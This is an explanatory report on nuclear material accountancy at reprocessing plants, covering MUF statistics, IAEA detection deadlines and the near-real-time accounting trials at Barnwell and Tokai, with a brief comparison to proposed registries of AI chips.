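# Near-real-time accountancy and how often balances of AI chips should be closed

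## What is a material balance, and what does closing one show?

Near-real-time accountancy is a method of checking a nuclear plant for missing material every few days while the plant runs. It grew in the 1970s out of nuclear material accountancy, in which a plant's operator calculates about once a year how much plutonium or uranium the plant should contain, measures how much it does contain, and reports the difference. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, then check the operator's figures. Both methods use the same calculation, called the material balance, and much the same statistics.

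Both matter most at reprocessing plants. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in nitric acid and chemically separates the plutonium and uranium from the radioactive waste. From the dissolving tank onwards, the plutonium is in a liquid that moves through tanks and pipes. There are no separate pieces to count, so the operator has to measure the plutonium, usually by multiplying the volume of the solution by its plutonium concentration.

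The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) distinguishes material in item form, such as individually identifiable fuel assemblies or drums, from material in bulk form, such as liquid, gas or powder. At a plant where everything is an item, the books and the stock should agree exactly, and any difference indicates a problem, even if it is only a clerical error. Early inspections at such plants aimed to detect a single missing item, according to *Development of Nuclear Materials Accounting for International Safeguards* (Markin, Augustson and colleagues, 1991). That aim makes little sense at a bulk plant, because a difference turns up at every check even when nobody has taken anything.

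### The balance equation

An operator begins by drawing a boundary around part of the plant. The space inside, the material balance area, has to be one where the operator can measure every transfer in or out and can determine the stock when necessary. For one area and one period of time, the balance is:

**MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

MUF stands for material unaccounted for; American regulators call it the inventory difference. The first three terms on the right make up the book inventory, the amount that should be in the area at the end of the period according to the records. The last term is the physical inventory, the amount the operator measures there. Closing a balance means taking the physical inventory and comparing it with the book inventory.

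An invented plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium in its material balance area, receives 1,000 kg in 100 batches, and ships out 985 kg as product and measured waste. The book inventory at the end of the year is 40 + 1,000 − 985 = 55 kg. The operator measures the stock and finds 52 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative one an apparent gain. Both occur even when nobody has diverted any material.

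Each physical inventory enters two balances, since the stock that closes one period opens the next. If the operator measured the closing stock 2 kg too low, this year's balance would look 2 kg short and next year's would show 2 kg too much. A single MUF therefore needs careful interpretation, because the 3 kg in the example may have left the plant by an unrecorded route, or it may all still be there and the instruments may be slightly off.

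### Measurement error

*Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) models a measured amount as the true amount plus a random error and a systematic error. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, while systematic error stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. For example, a gauge that reads 0.3% high on Monday's batch also reads 0.3% high on Tuesday's.

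Random and systematic errors accumulate differently over a year. Each of the 100 batches in the example holds 10 kg. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.5%, or 0.05 kg a batch. High and low readings partly cancel, so the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of batches and reaches 0.5 kg after 100. A systematic error of 0.3% would be smaller on each batch, at 0.03 kg, but it is always in the same direction, so it would add up to 3 kg after 100 batches. In a plant with a large flow, calibration therefore tends to limit accuracy, and taking more readings with the same instruments helps little.

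Sigma-MUF, written σ below, is the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce. If the errors in the four terms are independent, σ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With errors of 3 kg on the receipts, 2 kg on the shipments, 1 kg on the opening inventory and 1.4 kg on the closing inventory, σ is √(9 + 4 + 1 + 1.96), or about 4 kg. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* derives the full formula term by term, including a correction that lowers σ. The same gauges usually measure the opening and closing stock, so part of their systematic error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

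A MUF of 3 kg is unremarkable when σ is 4 kg. In practice, σ is expressed as a percentage of the material that passes through a plant. The IAEA's reference values are 1% for plutonium reprocessing plants, 0.5% for plants that make plutonium fuel, and 0.2% for uranium enrichment plants. The agency set these values in the 1970s from operating experience. Because the percentage is fixed, σ in kilograms grows with the size of the plant, even though the amount of plutonium in a bomb stays the same.

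### The test

*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) describes the usual rule for deciding when a MUF is too large to be explained by measurement error. The inspector fixes an alarm threshold in advance, treats any MUF above it as a signal of loss, and attributes any MUF below it to measurement error. The false alarm probability is the chance of a signal when nothing is missing, and the detection probability, or power, is the chance of a signal when a stated amount is missing.

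Both follow from the shape of the error. MUF adds up many separate measurements, so its error follows something close to a normal, bell-shaped curve. With nothing missing, the curve centres on zero, and 5% of it lies above 1.645σ. An inspector who will accept a 5% false alarm probability puts the threshold there. If an amount M has gone, the whole curve moves up by M and keeps its width, and the share of it above the threshold becomes:

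**detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z)**

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, and z is the threshold in units of σ, in this case 1.645. A loss equal to the threshold has a detection probability of Φ(0), or 50%. For a detection probability of 95%, M/σ − 1.645 must equal 1.645, so M must be 3.29σ. Safeguards specialists round this to 3.3σ and use it as a rule of thumb for the smallest loss that a balance can reliably detect.

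| Loss in units of σ | Loss in the example (σ = 4 kg) | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 kg | 5% |
| 1 | 4 kg | 26% |
| 1.645 | 6.6 kg | 50% |
| 2 | 8 kg | 64% |
| 3 | 12 kg | 91% |
| 3.29 | 13.2 kg | 95% |

Inspectors care most about the 8 kg row because 8 kg is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. A loss of that size would go undetected at the invented plant about one time in three, even though the plant is small and has good instruments.

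At a large commercial plant the result is much worse. Burr and colleagues consider a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a σ of 0.3% of throughput, which they regard as reasonably small. That makes σ 24 kg and 3.3σ about 79 kg (the paper prints 92 kg, which is a multiplication error). By the formula above, the loss of one significant quantity would raise an alarm about 9% of the time, only slightly more often than if nothing were missing. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) cites a more pessimistic 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Rokkasho plant in Japan. Miller assumed a 1% uncertainty and one inventory a year, and arrived at 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. Most of the difference between 79 kg and 246 kg comes from the assumed measurement uncertainty.

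Moving the threshold helps only to a limited extent. Burr and colleagues put the usual setting between 2σ and 3σ, which is higher than 1.645σ. At 3σ a false alarm comes about once in 740 balances, but a loss must then exceed 4.6σ to be detected 95% of the time. Lyman would lower the threshold and accept more false alarms to catch more losses, as airports do. That has some merit, but even with a false alarm in one balance out of five, 95% detection would need a loss of about 2.5σ, or 60 kg at the 8,000 kg plant.

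A balance that closes without an alarm shows only that a loss larger than about 3.3σ probably did not occur. An alarm does not prove theft either. Lyman describes a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan where MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Most of this was powder still inside the plant, which had stuck to the equipment and settled in cracks and corners. The operator spent $100 million on removing and cleaning the old glove boxes (the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium) and installing new ones, and announced in November 1996 that it had brought MUF below 10 kg.

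### Why the traditional closing is yearly

Material that stays in and around the equipment, as the powder at Tokai did, is called hold-up, and it is the main reason operators do not close a full balance more often. They can estimate hold-up from models of the equipment, but the IAEA warns that such estimates are less certain than ordinary accountancy measurements. A running reprocessing plant also has plutonium in separation vessels through which solution flows continuously, and it is hard to measure how much is in them at a given moment.

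The traditional method is to stop the plant once a year, flush the solution out of the process equipment and collect it in tanks where staff can measure its volume and concentration well. In *Safeguards modeling for studies of pyroprocessing input accountancy and fuel impacts*, Barker, Hargreaves and colleagues list this "shutdown cleanout" among the standard safeguards at reprocessing plants. It puts most of the plutonium in an easily measured form at a single moment. But it halts production, and the flush can come months after a loss, as Cipiti points out in *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems*. If plutonium left in the second week of the accounting year, the loss would not show up in a balance until the year had ended. According to Markin and colleagues, it was clear by the mid-1970s that this kind of accounting could not detect the loss of a significant quantity in good time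 at the large plants then being planned.

Closing balances more often allows earlier detection, but testing at each closing can reduce the overall chance of detecting a loss. Avenhaus and colleagues considered a diverter who spreads a fixed total loss over the year in whatever pattern is hardest to detect. They showed that, for a given false alarm probability, the most powerful test against that diverter is a single test on the whole year's balance, ignoring every closing in between. Waiting until the end of the year therefore gives an inspector the best chance of catching the loss, but the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium is detection within about a month, which requires testing sooner, on less evidence.

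People who propose international limits on AI are interested in this system because the chips that train the largest AI models resemble plutonium in some useful ways. Frontier developers need thousands of them, and so few companies can make them that an authority could in principle follow each chip from the factory onwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty on this basis for governments that do not trust each other. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens these registries to nuclear material accountancy, but notes that plutonium, unlike chips, gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up. Each chip also has a serial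 number, so most of the measurement error described above disappears, and a balance of chips should come out at exactly zero. Accounts of chips or nuclear material cover only declared stock. The IAEA's early reliance on inspecting known facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

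## How were the deadlines for detecting a diversion of plutonium set?

The one-month goal for separated plutonium grew out of the model agreement for the IAEA inspections that states without nuclear weapons must accept when they join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement's stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but it puts no number on "timely" or "significant". The IAEA left that to a standing group of technical advisers. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that the advisers worked on the problem for several years and sent the agency their figures in 1977.

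### From a quantity to a deadline

The reasoning starts with an amount of material, called the significant quantity, and ends with a length of time. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which the fissile isotope uranium-235 makes up at least 20%, it is 25 kg of that isotope. These figures allow for the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing and machining. They are not critical masses, which are the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

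The deadline depends on how much work is needed to turn the diverted material into a bomb. The IAEA defines conversion time as the time needed to turn a given form of material into the finished metal components of a weapon. It assumes that the state has already built every workshop it needs, rehearsed the process on substitute materials, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate therefore covers only the chemistry and metalworking, and leaves out transport to the workshop and final assembly.

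A deadline for detection follows from this. In its 2001 glossary the IAEA stated that, for a state assumed to be prepared in this way, detection time should roughly match conversion time, and it set three timeliness goals:

| Material at the moment of diversion | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds and mixtures, such as plutonium nitrate, plutonium oxide or fresh plutonium fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
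| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

In this table, the time needed to turn plutonium into a weapon component gets shorter as the plutonium passes through a reprocessing plant. It would take one to three months when the plutonium arrives in spent fuel, but only one to three weeks once it leaves the separation stage as a nitrate solution. The IAEA adds that pure compounds belong towards the lower end of that range.

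The goals govern how often inspectors check for abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity in one action or over a short time. The balance itself is used to detect protracted diversion, in which someone takes the same amount in small portions over a whole balance period. A one-month goal therefore doesn't automatically require a monthly balance. In a storeroom, an inspector can count containers and check seals instead. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, a paper from the IAEA, describes the spent fuel pond and the plutonium store as relatively simple to verify for this reason. The process area between them is harder to verify.

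### What State-level safeguards changed

For many years the IAEA applied the same timetable to every country. Its Safeguards Criteria, written between 1988 and 1995, fixed the checks for each type of facility on the premise that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. The 2001 glossary allowed longer deadlines for a state where the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Since then the IAEA has drawn up a separate approach for individual states. Its planners work out the routes a state could take to acquire one significant quantity in metal form. They then set a performance target for detecting activity along those routes, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within a stated period. They also consider the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounts and its record of cooperation.

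The 2022 glossary gives the same conversion times as the 2001 edition but defines detection time more loosely. It was the maximum time that may pass before detection, and it is now an estimate of the time available. The IAEA has also dropped the list of three goals from its entries on safeguards concepts, although another entry still ties the frequency of inspections to "timeliness detection goals". The one-month figure therefore remains a reference point, but the target for a particular state is in an internal document that outsiders cannot check.

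Part of the reason for the change was practical. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, reports that the agency rarely met its timeliness goals and lacked the resources for many more or longer inspections. Moving effort away from low-risk facilities makes sense under those conditions, but it does less to reduce the inspections needed at a reprocessing plant, because any country that has prepared can turn separated plutonium into metal in a few chemical steps.

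### The yearly balance against the deadline

Suppose an operator closes its balance every 31 December, and someone removes 8 kg of plutonium as nitrate solution on 10 January. On the IAEA's figures, weapon components could be ready between 17 and 31 January. The first full balance that could reveal the loss closes on 31 December, eleven months later. The state then has 30 days to send in its report, and the IAEA usually issues its formal conclusion within 60 days of the end of the month in which it verified the inventory. The conclusion would therefore come around the beginning of March, more than a year after the theft.

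Even then, the balance would probably miss the diversion. At the IAEA's reference value of 1%, a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year has a σ of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. With a 5% false alarm probability, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg is about 6%. Better instruments, with a σ of 0.3%, raise that chance only to the 9% calculated earlier.

The same formula gives the largest plant at which a yearly balance could detect a diversion of 8 kg with 95% probability. For that, σ must be no more than 8/3.29, or 2.4 kg. If σ is 0.3% of throughput, the plant could process about 810 kg of plutonium a year. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1% plutonium, so this is roughly 80 tonnes of fuel. If σ is 1% of throughput, the limit falls to 24 tonnes.

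OTA, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reached a similar figure in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). It concluded that conventional accountancy could not be sure of detecting the diversion of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year at plants processing much more than about 100 tonnes. The Tokai plant in Japan, at about 90 tonnes, was near the limit, and Rokkasho, then under construction, was well beyond it. OTA thought large plants would have to adopt near-real-time accountancy, which the IAEA had not yet proven at that scale. It doubted that even this would be accurate enough.

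Cochran argues that a state with a large safeguarded plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection. The figures above support this for a single theft judged on a yearly balance. A state that repeated the theft every month would run a larger risk, because it would remove 96 kg over the year. The yearly balance would detect that loss about one time in three if the measurement error (σ) were 80 kg, and 99% of the time if it were 24 kg. Much of the disagreement about large plants is over which of these errors is realistic.

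Near-real-time accountancy was a remedy for the lateness of the yearly balance, and its proponents hoped it would also help with the measurement error.

### Are the goals too lax?

Much of the criticism of the deadlines has come through the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group that favours tighter limits on civil plutonium. Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, presented his paper at one of its conferences. He objects to the quantity, the deadlines, and the lack of any time to act on a warning.

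He cites NRDC estimates of the weapon-grade plutonium needed for a simple fission bomb. For an explosion of 20 kilotons, about the power of the 1945 bombs, a builder with low technical skill would need 6 kg and a highly skilled one 3 kg. For one kiloton, the figures are 3 kg and 1 kg. The NRDC has proposed cutting the IAEA's significant quantity from 8 kg to roughly 1 kg. The disagreement is partly about how skilled a builder to plan for. With an allowance for processing losses on top of the 6 kg, 8 kg looks fair for a beginner's first weapon, but it is far too high for an experienced designer. The choice greatly affects how likely accountancy is to detect the loss of a significant quantity. At a plant processing 80 tonnes of fuel a year, with a σ of 2.4 kg, a yearly balance would detect a loss of 8 kg about 95% of the time and a loss of 1 kg about 11% of the time.

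Cochran accepts the estimate of 7–10 days for converting metal into bomb components and checks it against the Hiroshima bomb. By his reckoning, the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge had produced barely enough material for the bomb by 14 July 1945, and the last components left New Mexico by air on 26 July. If transport to Los Alamos took two days, the laboratory's staff must have made the last parts in nine days or less. He is therefore puzzled that the detection goal for the same material is a month. He also considers three weeks too long for compounds, since a small shielded laboratory could turn several significant quantities into metal in a few days. For spent fuel, he would apply the shorter times for separated plutonium to any state that already has a reprocessing plant of pilot scale or larger. In each case he wants the detection goal set at the lower end of the range of conversion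 times.

Cochran's remaining objection is harder to meet by changing the deadline. He argues that even a month is too short for the IAEA's staff to report to its Board of Governors, for the Board to report to the United Nations Security Council, and for diplomatic pressure to have any effect. A goal of one week would give more warning, but the bomb-maker would still be only days from finishing. He concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not have bomb quantities of separated plutonium, or the plants that produce it. Gilinsky and Sokolski make a similar argument in *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?* (2014). They would reserve the word "safeguarding" for inspections that detect a diversion early enough for others to stop the bomb, and call everything else "monitoring". By that standard, the IAEA can only monitor a reprocessing plant.

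The main defence of the goals is that they are planning targets. Cochran himself reports that the advisers offered their 1977 figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and that the agency accepted them as such, not as requirements. The conversion times also assume that a state has prepared everything else in advance, so a less prepared state would need longer. The IAEA supplements accountancy with seals, cameras and radiation monitors, and counts on the risk of early detection to deter states from trying, an effect it calls essentially impossible to quantify. OTA agreed that looking only at measurement error underestimates the system as a whole, but found it hard to determine how much confidence the other measures add.

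That is a reasonable defence of one month as a rule for scheduling inspectors, but it does not address the complaint about time to act. Meeting the goals also doesn't prove much about a state that hides its work elsewhere. According to Roberts, the IAEA appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, yet it detected the violation in only one, North Korea.

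### Detecting, confirming and responding

The dispute is easier to follow if the time after a diversion is divided into three parts. The time to detect runs from the diversion to the first signal that something may be missing. The time to confirm runs from that signal to a finding that measurement error, a clerical mistake or material stuck in the equipment cannot explain it. The time to respond runs from the finding to an action that stops the material from being used. For a warning to be of use in preventing a bomb:

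**time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < conversion time + time for transport and assembly**

The timeliness goals cover only the time to detect a possible diversion, and confirming one can take much longer. A broken seal or a gap in a camera's recording may give a signal within days, but the IAEA notes that such a signal does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, so inspectors have to verify the material itself. If they need more access than routine inspections allow, they must first consult the state. The operator of the Tokai fuel plant took until late 1996 to reduce the MUF that had built up by 1994.

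The inspectors do not control what happens next. OTA points out that the IAEA cannot compel a state to do anything. It can refer a dispute to the Security Council, which can make binding demands and ultimately authorise force, if its members agree. Roberts found no consensus on how to treat a state that may have broken its commitments.

Under the IAEA's ordinary reporting times, the sum can far exceed the limit. With monthly checks, up to 30 days may pass before an inspector sees a sign of the loss. The agency then usually reports the inspection results to the state within 60 days, and even that report is preliminary. So 90 days could pass before any government begins to respond, while converting plutonium nitrate takes one to three weeks. Inspectors would presumably move faster if they suspected a theft, and the model agreement has a procedure for urgent cases. Checking weekly instead of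 monthly would cut the time to detect by about three weeks but would not shorten the time to confirm or respond.

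## How can a running plant close its balance every few days, and what did trials find?

To close a balance every week, an operator has to find out how much plutonium is in the plant without stopping it. Decades ago, staff at two reprocessing plants at the Hanford site in Washington State, which produced plutonium for American nuclear weapons, estimated the stock in the running process every month, mainly from tank readings they took anyway. The first of the two plants started up in 1952. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) reports that C. G. Hough, who had evaluated MUF at Hanford and later worked for the IAEA, described the practice at a workshop in Karlsruhe, West Germany, in December 1980.

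By then Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, was promoting a more ambitious version for civil plants. In *The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants*, Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley (1979) proposed dividing a plant into small sections and closing a balance around each one during operation. A small section contains less plutonium, so the same percentage error amounts to fewer kilograms. They stressed that this would supplement the periodic shutdown and clean-out, which was still needed to give the accounts a reliable starting point. Their evidence came from computer models, because nobody had yet installed a complete system in a reprocessing plant.

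The Karlsruhe workshop aimed to examine such claims on a common basis. Its members came from research centres, plant operators and inspectorates in Europe, Japan and the United States, and they first agreed on the design of an imaginary plant.

### The reference plant

The plant processes 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing 10 tonnes of plutonium. That is about 50 kg of plutonium on each of 200 operating days. In normal operation, the process area holds about 555 kg:

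| Location | Plutonium | How the operator obtains the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 buffer tanks | 525 kg | Measurement |
| Pulsed columns | 12 kg | Assumption or model |
| Other separation and oxidation equipment | 6 kg | Assumption or model |
| Evaporator | 12 kg | Assumption or model |

Frequent balances are feasible because about 95% of the plutonium is in the buffer tanks, which hold solution between stages of the process until the next stage is ready for it. Staff at reprocessing plants already know how to measure plutonium in a tank, because they do it for every batch of dissolved fuel that enters the process. The workshop therefore proposed measuring only the tanks, using measurements that the operator needs anyway.

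### One closing, step by step

For each tank, the staff:

1. Stir the solution until its concentration is the same throughout.
2. Measure the volume. The usual method is to blow air slowly through a tube that ends near the bottom of the tank. The pressure needed to push out a bubble depends on the depth and density of the liquid, and a second tube at a different height gives the density. Hakkila and colleagues list an accuracy of 0.1% for this method.
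3. Draw a sample and send it to the laboratory.
4. Prepare the sample and measure its plutonium concentration.
5. Multiply the volume by the concentration.

The operator adds up the results for all the tanks, plus 30 kg for the equipment, to get the closing inventory. The figure for receipts comes from the tank where staff measure each batch of dissolved fuel. The shipments are the plutonium product and the waste.

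In an invented five-day balance at this plant, the opening inventory was 525 kg in the tanks plus the assumed 30 kg, or 555 kg. The plant received 250 kg and shipped 247 kg. At the close the tanks held 526 kg, so the closing inventory was 556 kg and MUF was 555 + 250 − 247 − 556 = 2 kg. The 30 kg appears in both inventories and cancels, so it doesn't matter much whether that figure is right, as long as the real amount stays the same from one closing to the next. If the equipment held 3 kg more at the end than at the beginning, the balance would show an extra 3 kg missing, even though all of it was still in the plant.

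Solution stays in a buffer tank for about 8 to 24 hours. The workshop wanted the staff to finish all five steps within that time where possible. The shortest practical balance interval would then depend on how solution moves through the plant, not on laboratory delays. An inspector could also check the operator's result on the same solution before it moved on. Closing the balance much more often than this would add little, since the staff would largely be measuring the same solution again.

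The workshop's measurement specialists doubted that the laboratory could keep up. They thought staff could take all the samples within an hour if no sampling station had to handle more than six, but they allowed up to a week for the analysis. The samples and recorded levels would still give the stock at a definite moment, but the result would arrive days later, when the solution had left the tank and nobody could measure it again. A week's delay could also use up the whole conversion time for plutonium nitrate.

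A weekly balance depends far more than a yearly one on how well the operator measures the stock in the tanks. M. Küchle of the Karlsruhe research centre estimated the systematic errors for a plant of this size. Over a year, the errors in the flows gave a σ of about 54 kg, nearly all from the tank used to measure the incoming fuel. Over a working week, they gave only 1.4 kg. The stock in the tanks, which Küchle assumed the operator could measure to within 1%, was uncertain by about 5.7 kg however long the period. As in a yearly balance, part of the systematic error in the stock measurements cancels if the stock is similar at the start and end of the period and the gauges do not drift.

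### The plutonium outside the tanks

The 30 kg in the equipment is harder to measure. A pulsed column is a tall vessel in which an acid solution and an oily solvent flow past each other while a pump shakes them, so that plutonium passes from one liquid to the other. The plutonium concentration changes from top to bottom, and stirring the contents to take a representative sample would stop the separation.

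The workshop either held the 30 kg of plutonium in the equipment constant in its calculations or let it vary by 10% (3 kg). That was optimistic given data from the pilot reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, where the acid level in tanks fluctuated by about 50% over short periods. The measurement specialists who looked at the data concluded that one should expect similarly large fluctuations in the plutonium. A 50% fluctuation would be 15 kg, almost two significant quantities. Küchle found a smaller but still substantial effect. When he raised the uncertainty of the plutonium in the equipment from 5% to 25%, the σ for the whole stock rose from 5.8 kg to 8.6 kg.

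If the amount of plutonium in a column varies too much to treat as constant, the operator can estimate it with one of three models that Gupta describes. The simplest assumes that the concentration changes exponentially along the column. Another divides the column into a series of ideal stages and adds up the plutonium in each. The third starts from the amount present in steady operation, which the staff can find by draining the column once, and adjusts it as the measured concentrations and flows change. All three work best when the column runs steadily, but the operator needs them least then.

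Los Alamos used a model of the third type in trials at Barnwell in South Carolina. Cobb, Dayem and Baker (1981), in *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant*, give its form as:

**H = H<sub>f</sub>C<sub>f</sub> + H<sub>p</sub>C<sub>p</sub> + H<sub>w</sub>C<sub>w</sub>**

H is the amount of material in the column. The three values of C are the measured concentrations in the feed, product and waste streams, and the other three are constants that engineers determine for each column by experiment and calculation. Earlier Los Alamos studies had suggested that an estimate within 10% would be good enough. To check the model, the Barnwell staff drained the columns after four of the trial runs and measured what came out. *Materials Loss-Detection Sensitivities Using Process-Grade Measurements at AGNS BNFP* (Dayem, Hakkila and colleagues, 1982) reports that the estimated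 total was always too low, by 1% to 35%. The 30 kg in the example above cancels from one closing to the next because it is constant, but a shortfall that varies this much would not.

Operators can avoid part of the problem by choosing when to close the balance. Studies for the Tokai plant in Japan suggested closing it when the evaporator was empty. Hakkila, Barnes and colleagues (1989), in *Near-Real-Time Verification Approaches for the Process Area of Reprocessing Plants*, modelled ten-day balances at plants of different sizes. At a plant with a large flow, errors for the columns mattered little because errors in the receipts and shipments were much larger. The columns made a noticeable difference only where the flow was small and the tanks held little plutonium.

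### Testing with uranium at Barnwell

The workshop concluded from its simulations that near-real-time accountancy would detect smaller losses, and detect them sooner, than conventional accountancy (the next section examines those results). It called for practical demonstrations, and some were already under way. They differed a good deal in how closely they resembled a working plutonium plant:

| Plant | Dates | Material |
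|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe reference plant | 1980–82 | None (simulation) |
| Barnwell, United States | 1980–81 | Natural uranium |
| Tokai, Japan | 1985 and 1986 | Plutonium from power reactor fuel |
| Dounreay, United Kingdom | September 1985 to February 1986 | Plutonium from fast reactor fuel |
| Karlsruhe pilot plant, West Germany | Mid-1980s | Plutonium from spent fuel |

Allied-General Nuclear Services built the Barnwell plant to process 1,500 tonnes of spent fuel a year but never ran it on spent fuel. The company instead used it to develop a computerised accounting system, which it tested with natural uranium. John Ellis, who worked for the company, describes the programme in *Development and Testing of a Near Real-Time Accounting System*. Between 1977 and 1979, staff sent almost 500 tonnes of uranium through the process. When funding fell in 1980, they changed to "miniruns" of about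 a week, in which 400–500 kg of uranium circulated through the part of the plant intended for purifying plutonium. This loop included four pulsed columns, an evaporator and seven tanks.

A computer read the plant's instruments every four minutes, and programs from Los Alamos closed a balance every hour. Most of the instruments were process gauges that the company had installed to run the plant. In three of the 1980 runs, the staff removed uranium a total of 28 times to test whether the accounts would show it. Some removals took minutes and others took 12 hours or more. In one run, the people who kept the accounts did not know when the removals would happen.

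Cobb and colleagues present encouraging results. Staff removed 5.2, 2.6, 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kg in turn from one storage tank. The two largest removals triggered clear alarms and the other three triggered none. In the run with unannounced removals, the balances around the columns showed two slow removals and an unplanned loss, in which uranium escaped rapidly into the waste. In the last run of the year, the analysts estimated a slow removal at 24 kg, and the plant's records later showed 21 kg. A flow meter had been giving trouble, but the analysts could calculate the same flow from the falling level in a tank. However, the paper gives selected examples and does not report how many of the 28 removals the system detected, so readers cannot derive a detection probability from it.

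The ordinary accounts for the five runs of 1980 showed an inventory difference of 13.3 kg out of 3,995 kg of uranium processed, slightly more than the 11.7 kg that two standard deviations of measurement error would explain. Ellis traced the excess to the first run, when the columns had overflowed and solvent containing uranium had escaped from the loop. Later runs recovered most of it. The solvent had probably been floating as an unnoticed layer in nearby storage tanks, where the measurements assumed a single, well-mixed liquid.

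Dayem and colleagues calculated how large a loss the Barnwell instruments could detect in one day, with a 50% chance of detection and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The loss was about 4 kg of uranium for a small storage tank, about 12 kg for the area around the columns, through which 144 kg of uranium passed each day, and about 18 kg for a larger area that included the evaporator. By the formula in the first section, a loss around the columns would have to be about 22 kg to have a 95% chance of detection. Dayem and colleagues acknowledged that their results generally fell short of international goals, and suggested better measurements of the waste streams and better estimates for the columns.

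Ellis was more optimistic about the plant as a whole. He estimated that at Barnwell, running at full capacity with 15,000 kg of plutonium a year, a balance closed every five days would have an uncertainty of 8 kg, against 75 kg for a yearly one. But a protracted diversion would show up only when the five-day balances were added together, and Ellis wrote that the method had no advantage for long periods. He also warned that a radioactive plant could not yet match the measurement accuracy reached with uranium, because sampling and analysis are harder there. He expected the true uncertainty to be slightly more than double.

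### An alarm without a theft

A later analysis of the Barnwell data shows what an operator might have to do after an alarm. *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) used 95 hours of data from Minirun 6 in May 1981. PROSA is a program from Karlsruhe that applies several statistical tests to a series of balances. Beedgen drew the boundary around the four columns, leaving out the tanks, and closed 19 balances five hours apart.

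This was a severe test because the column readings were so imprecise. The operator's figures for their random error ranged from 20% to 76%, and Beedgen began with the lowest. Even if the plant had run exactly as designed, σ would have been about 8 kg for a balance in which only 30 kg of uranium entered the columns. He set the false alarm probability at 5% for the whole series and ran four tests. Three gave no alarm. The fourth gave one at the eighth balance, although he was not looking for any staged removal. The alarm was for an apparent gain of uranium, because the instruments measured more leaving the columns than entering them.

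Beedgen then looked for an explanation in the measurements. A faulty gauge had shown a column as empty for about 60 hours. He replaced those readings with the last good one, and averaged five hourly readings for each inventory to reduce the random error. When he reran the tests assuming a 25% error, none gave an alarm. The original alarm also disappeared if he assumed a 60% error for the column readings, which was within the operator's range.

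Correcting the faulty gauge is easy to defend, but assuming a larger error is harder to justify, because an operator who had stolen material could make the same argument. An inspector would need independent evidence of how accurate the column readings were, and Beedgen noted that little was known about their accuracy in routine operation. He was also unsure what a systematic error in a column reading meant, or how to carry it from one balance to the next.

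The Karlsruhe workshop had recommended a similar inquiry. Its evaluation specialists advised against shutting the plant down at the first alarm. The staff should first look for data errors, measurement bias, unmeasured losses, and material hidden in the equipment. They should clean out the plant only if they still could not tell whether anything was missing. This sequence avoids unnecessary shutdowns, but confirming a diversion takes longer.

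### Plutonium at Tokai

Tokai was a working reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards, so its results are more relevant than those from Barnwell. Tests of new safeguards methods began there under the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Exercise (TASTEX). One of its thirteen tasks produced an automated gauge for measuring solution volume. According to *Demonstration of an automated electromanometer for measurement of solution in accountability vessels*, the plant had used the gauge since September 1979 on the tanks where incoming solution and outgoing plutonium were measured.

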